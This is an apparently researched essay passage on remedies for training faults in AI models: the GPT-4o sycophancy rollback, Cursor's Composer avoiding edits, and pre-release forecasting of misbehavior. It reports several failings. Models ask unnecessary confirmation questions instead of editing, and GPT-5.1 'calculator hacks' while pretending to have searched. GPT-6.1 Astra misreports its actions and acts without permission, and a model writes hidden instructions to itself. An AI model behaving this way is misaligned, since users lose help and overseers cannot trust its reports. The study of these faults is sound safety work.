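The update did well in tests on fixed sets of questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to launch. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new reward, so it was likely to favor the behavior the reward encouraged. Cursor's argument that real users expose cheating therefore applies only to cheating that users dislike.

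The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says it needed that time to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems, but does not specify which problems.

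Even a switch to a familiar model therefore involves a transition. If traffic moved over at a steady rate, total exposure during the rollback equaled keeping everyone on the faulty version for another 12 hours, though with the revised prompt in place. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The rollback also undid any improvements from the update, such as its use of memory and more recent data.

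A rollback cannot repair faults that the earlier version already had. The essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that GPT-4o contributed to users' delusions and suicides even after the rollback. The author wrote it in an afternoon and offers this as an impression rather than a measurement. Still, the essay raises the question of how harmful the restored version was, which OpenAI's two accounts leave open because neither gives a rate of flattery before, during or after the update.

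Restoring an earlier version of a learner like Composer would not be enough, because the model would probably learn to avoid edits again under the same faulty reward. The operator would also have to correct the reward and keep sessions with the faulty version out of the new training data. Choosing a version to restore might be hard if editing had declined a little with each release.

### Catching faults before release

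After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI decided that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for flattery. Such a test catches only faults that somebody has already thought of, so OpenAI has since developed a broader check.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior and estimate how often each kind will occur after release. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews.

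One of the faults Williams and colleagues studied also began with a faulty reward. According to an OpenAI passage quoted by the forum commenter Jayjader, a training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools, and GPT-5.1 learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. This "calculator hacking" made up most of the model's deceptive behavior after release. Williams and colleagues found that their method would have revealed it before release.

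The method was much worse at predicting the rate of the same behavior in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, the largest error among 20 categories of misbehavior. An operator relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which are hard to avoid when a model uses tools. The actual rate does not show whether the behavior had survived a correction or whether something in training was still rewarding it.

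The forecasts were closer to the actual rates than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 11 of all 20 categories. The method is therefore most useful when behavior changes substantially, as operators hope it will after a correction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists calculator hacking and asking for unnecessary confirmation among the behaviors the company checks for before release. OpenAI had also seen unnecessary confirmation requests in GPT-5.1, and they resemble Composer's habit of asking questions instead of editing. It makes sense to keep checking a deployed learner for old faults too, because later training can bring them back.

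Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that OpenAI abandoned a planned October launch because the model, though less lazy, had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting. This fits the pattern of training that improves one behavior and disturbs others, although OpenAI's reported comments do not establish that the work on laziness caused the decline. OpenAI has also paused internal use of a model after incidents, built new tests from those incidents, and found that improving on the tests led to safer behavior in production.

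### What each remedy leaves in place

The companies combined several remedies, partly because they work at different speeds. The table compares how they used them.

| Remedy | Where the companies used it | When it takes effect | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Composer, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 | Before users meet the new version | Faults that the tests miss |
| Prompt instruction | GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 in Codex | As soon as the new prompt is live | The learned behavior in the weights |
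| Corrected reward | Composer, goblins | Over later training updates | Old behavior until training changes it |
| Filtered training data | Goblins | In models trained on the new data | Examples that the filter misses |
| Rollback | GPT-4o | After about 24 hours | Faults of the restored version |

OpenAI applied its fixes to GPT-4o in a sensible order for urgent cases. The prompt change limited the harm overnight, the rollback removed the faulty version, and OpenAI could then keep working on the feedback signal without making users wait. A prompt change is riskier as a long-term solution because, like a safety filter, it can hide the fact that the model itself is uncorrected. It also depends on the model following the instruction, and neither account reports how well the model did so.

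### Missing measurements

Companies choose which failures to describe, and an amusing fault with a known cause is easier to publish than a serious one that nobody understands. However, Pearl (2026) reports in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehavior in September 2026 under a new policy of publishing sooner, whether or not it had explained or fixed the problem. In one case, an unreleased model had written instructions to itself into summaries of its own work. OpenAI still decides what to report, so the number of disclosures does not show how common such faults are.

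None of the accounts compares a corrected model with an otherwise identical one that kept the old reward. Cursor ran controlled trials of its live training on Composer 1.5, in which the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These results are evidence that live training as a whole helped, but they do not isolate the effect of either reward correction. A company could hardly justify leaving some users with a dangerous fault for a comparison, but it could train an uncorrected copy in simulation.

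Cursor's edit chart is the closest these accounts come to a recovery curve. To measure the full transition, the company would also need to mark when the correction was made and record broken tool calls, unnecessary questions and damaged code for every version. At one release every five hours, that would give about 33 measurements in a week. Cursor already monitors users' reactions to each version, so it may already have much of this data. Its research lead, Federico Cassano, would not describe the reward signal in the Sequoia interview. Without knowing how the reward changed, outsiders could not tell whether a slow recovery came from the size of the correction or from the way the model learned.
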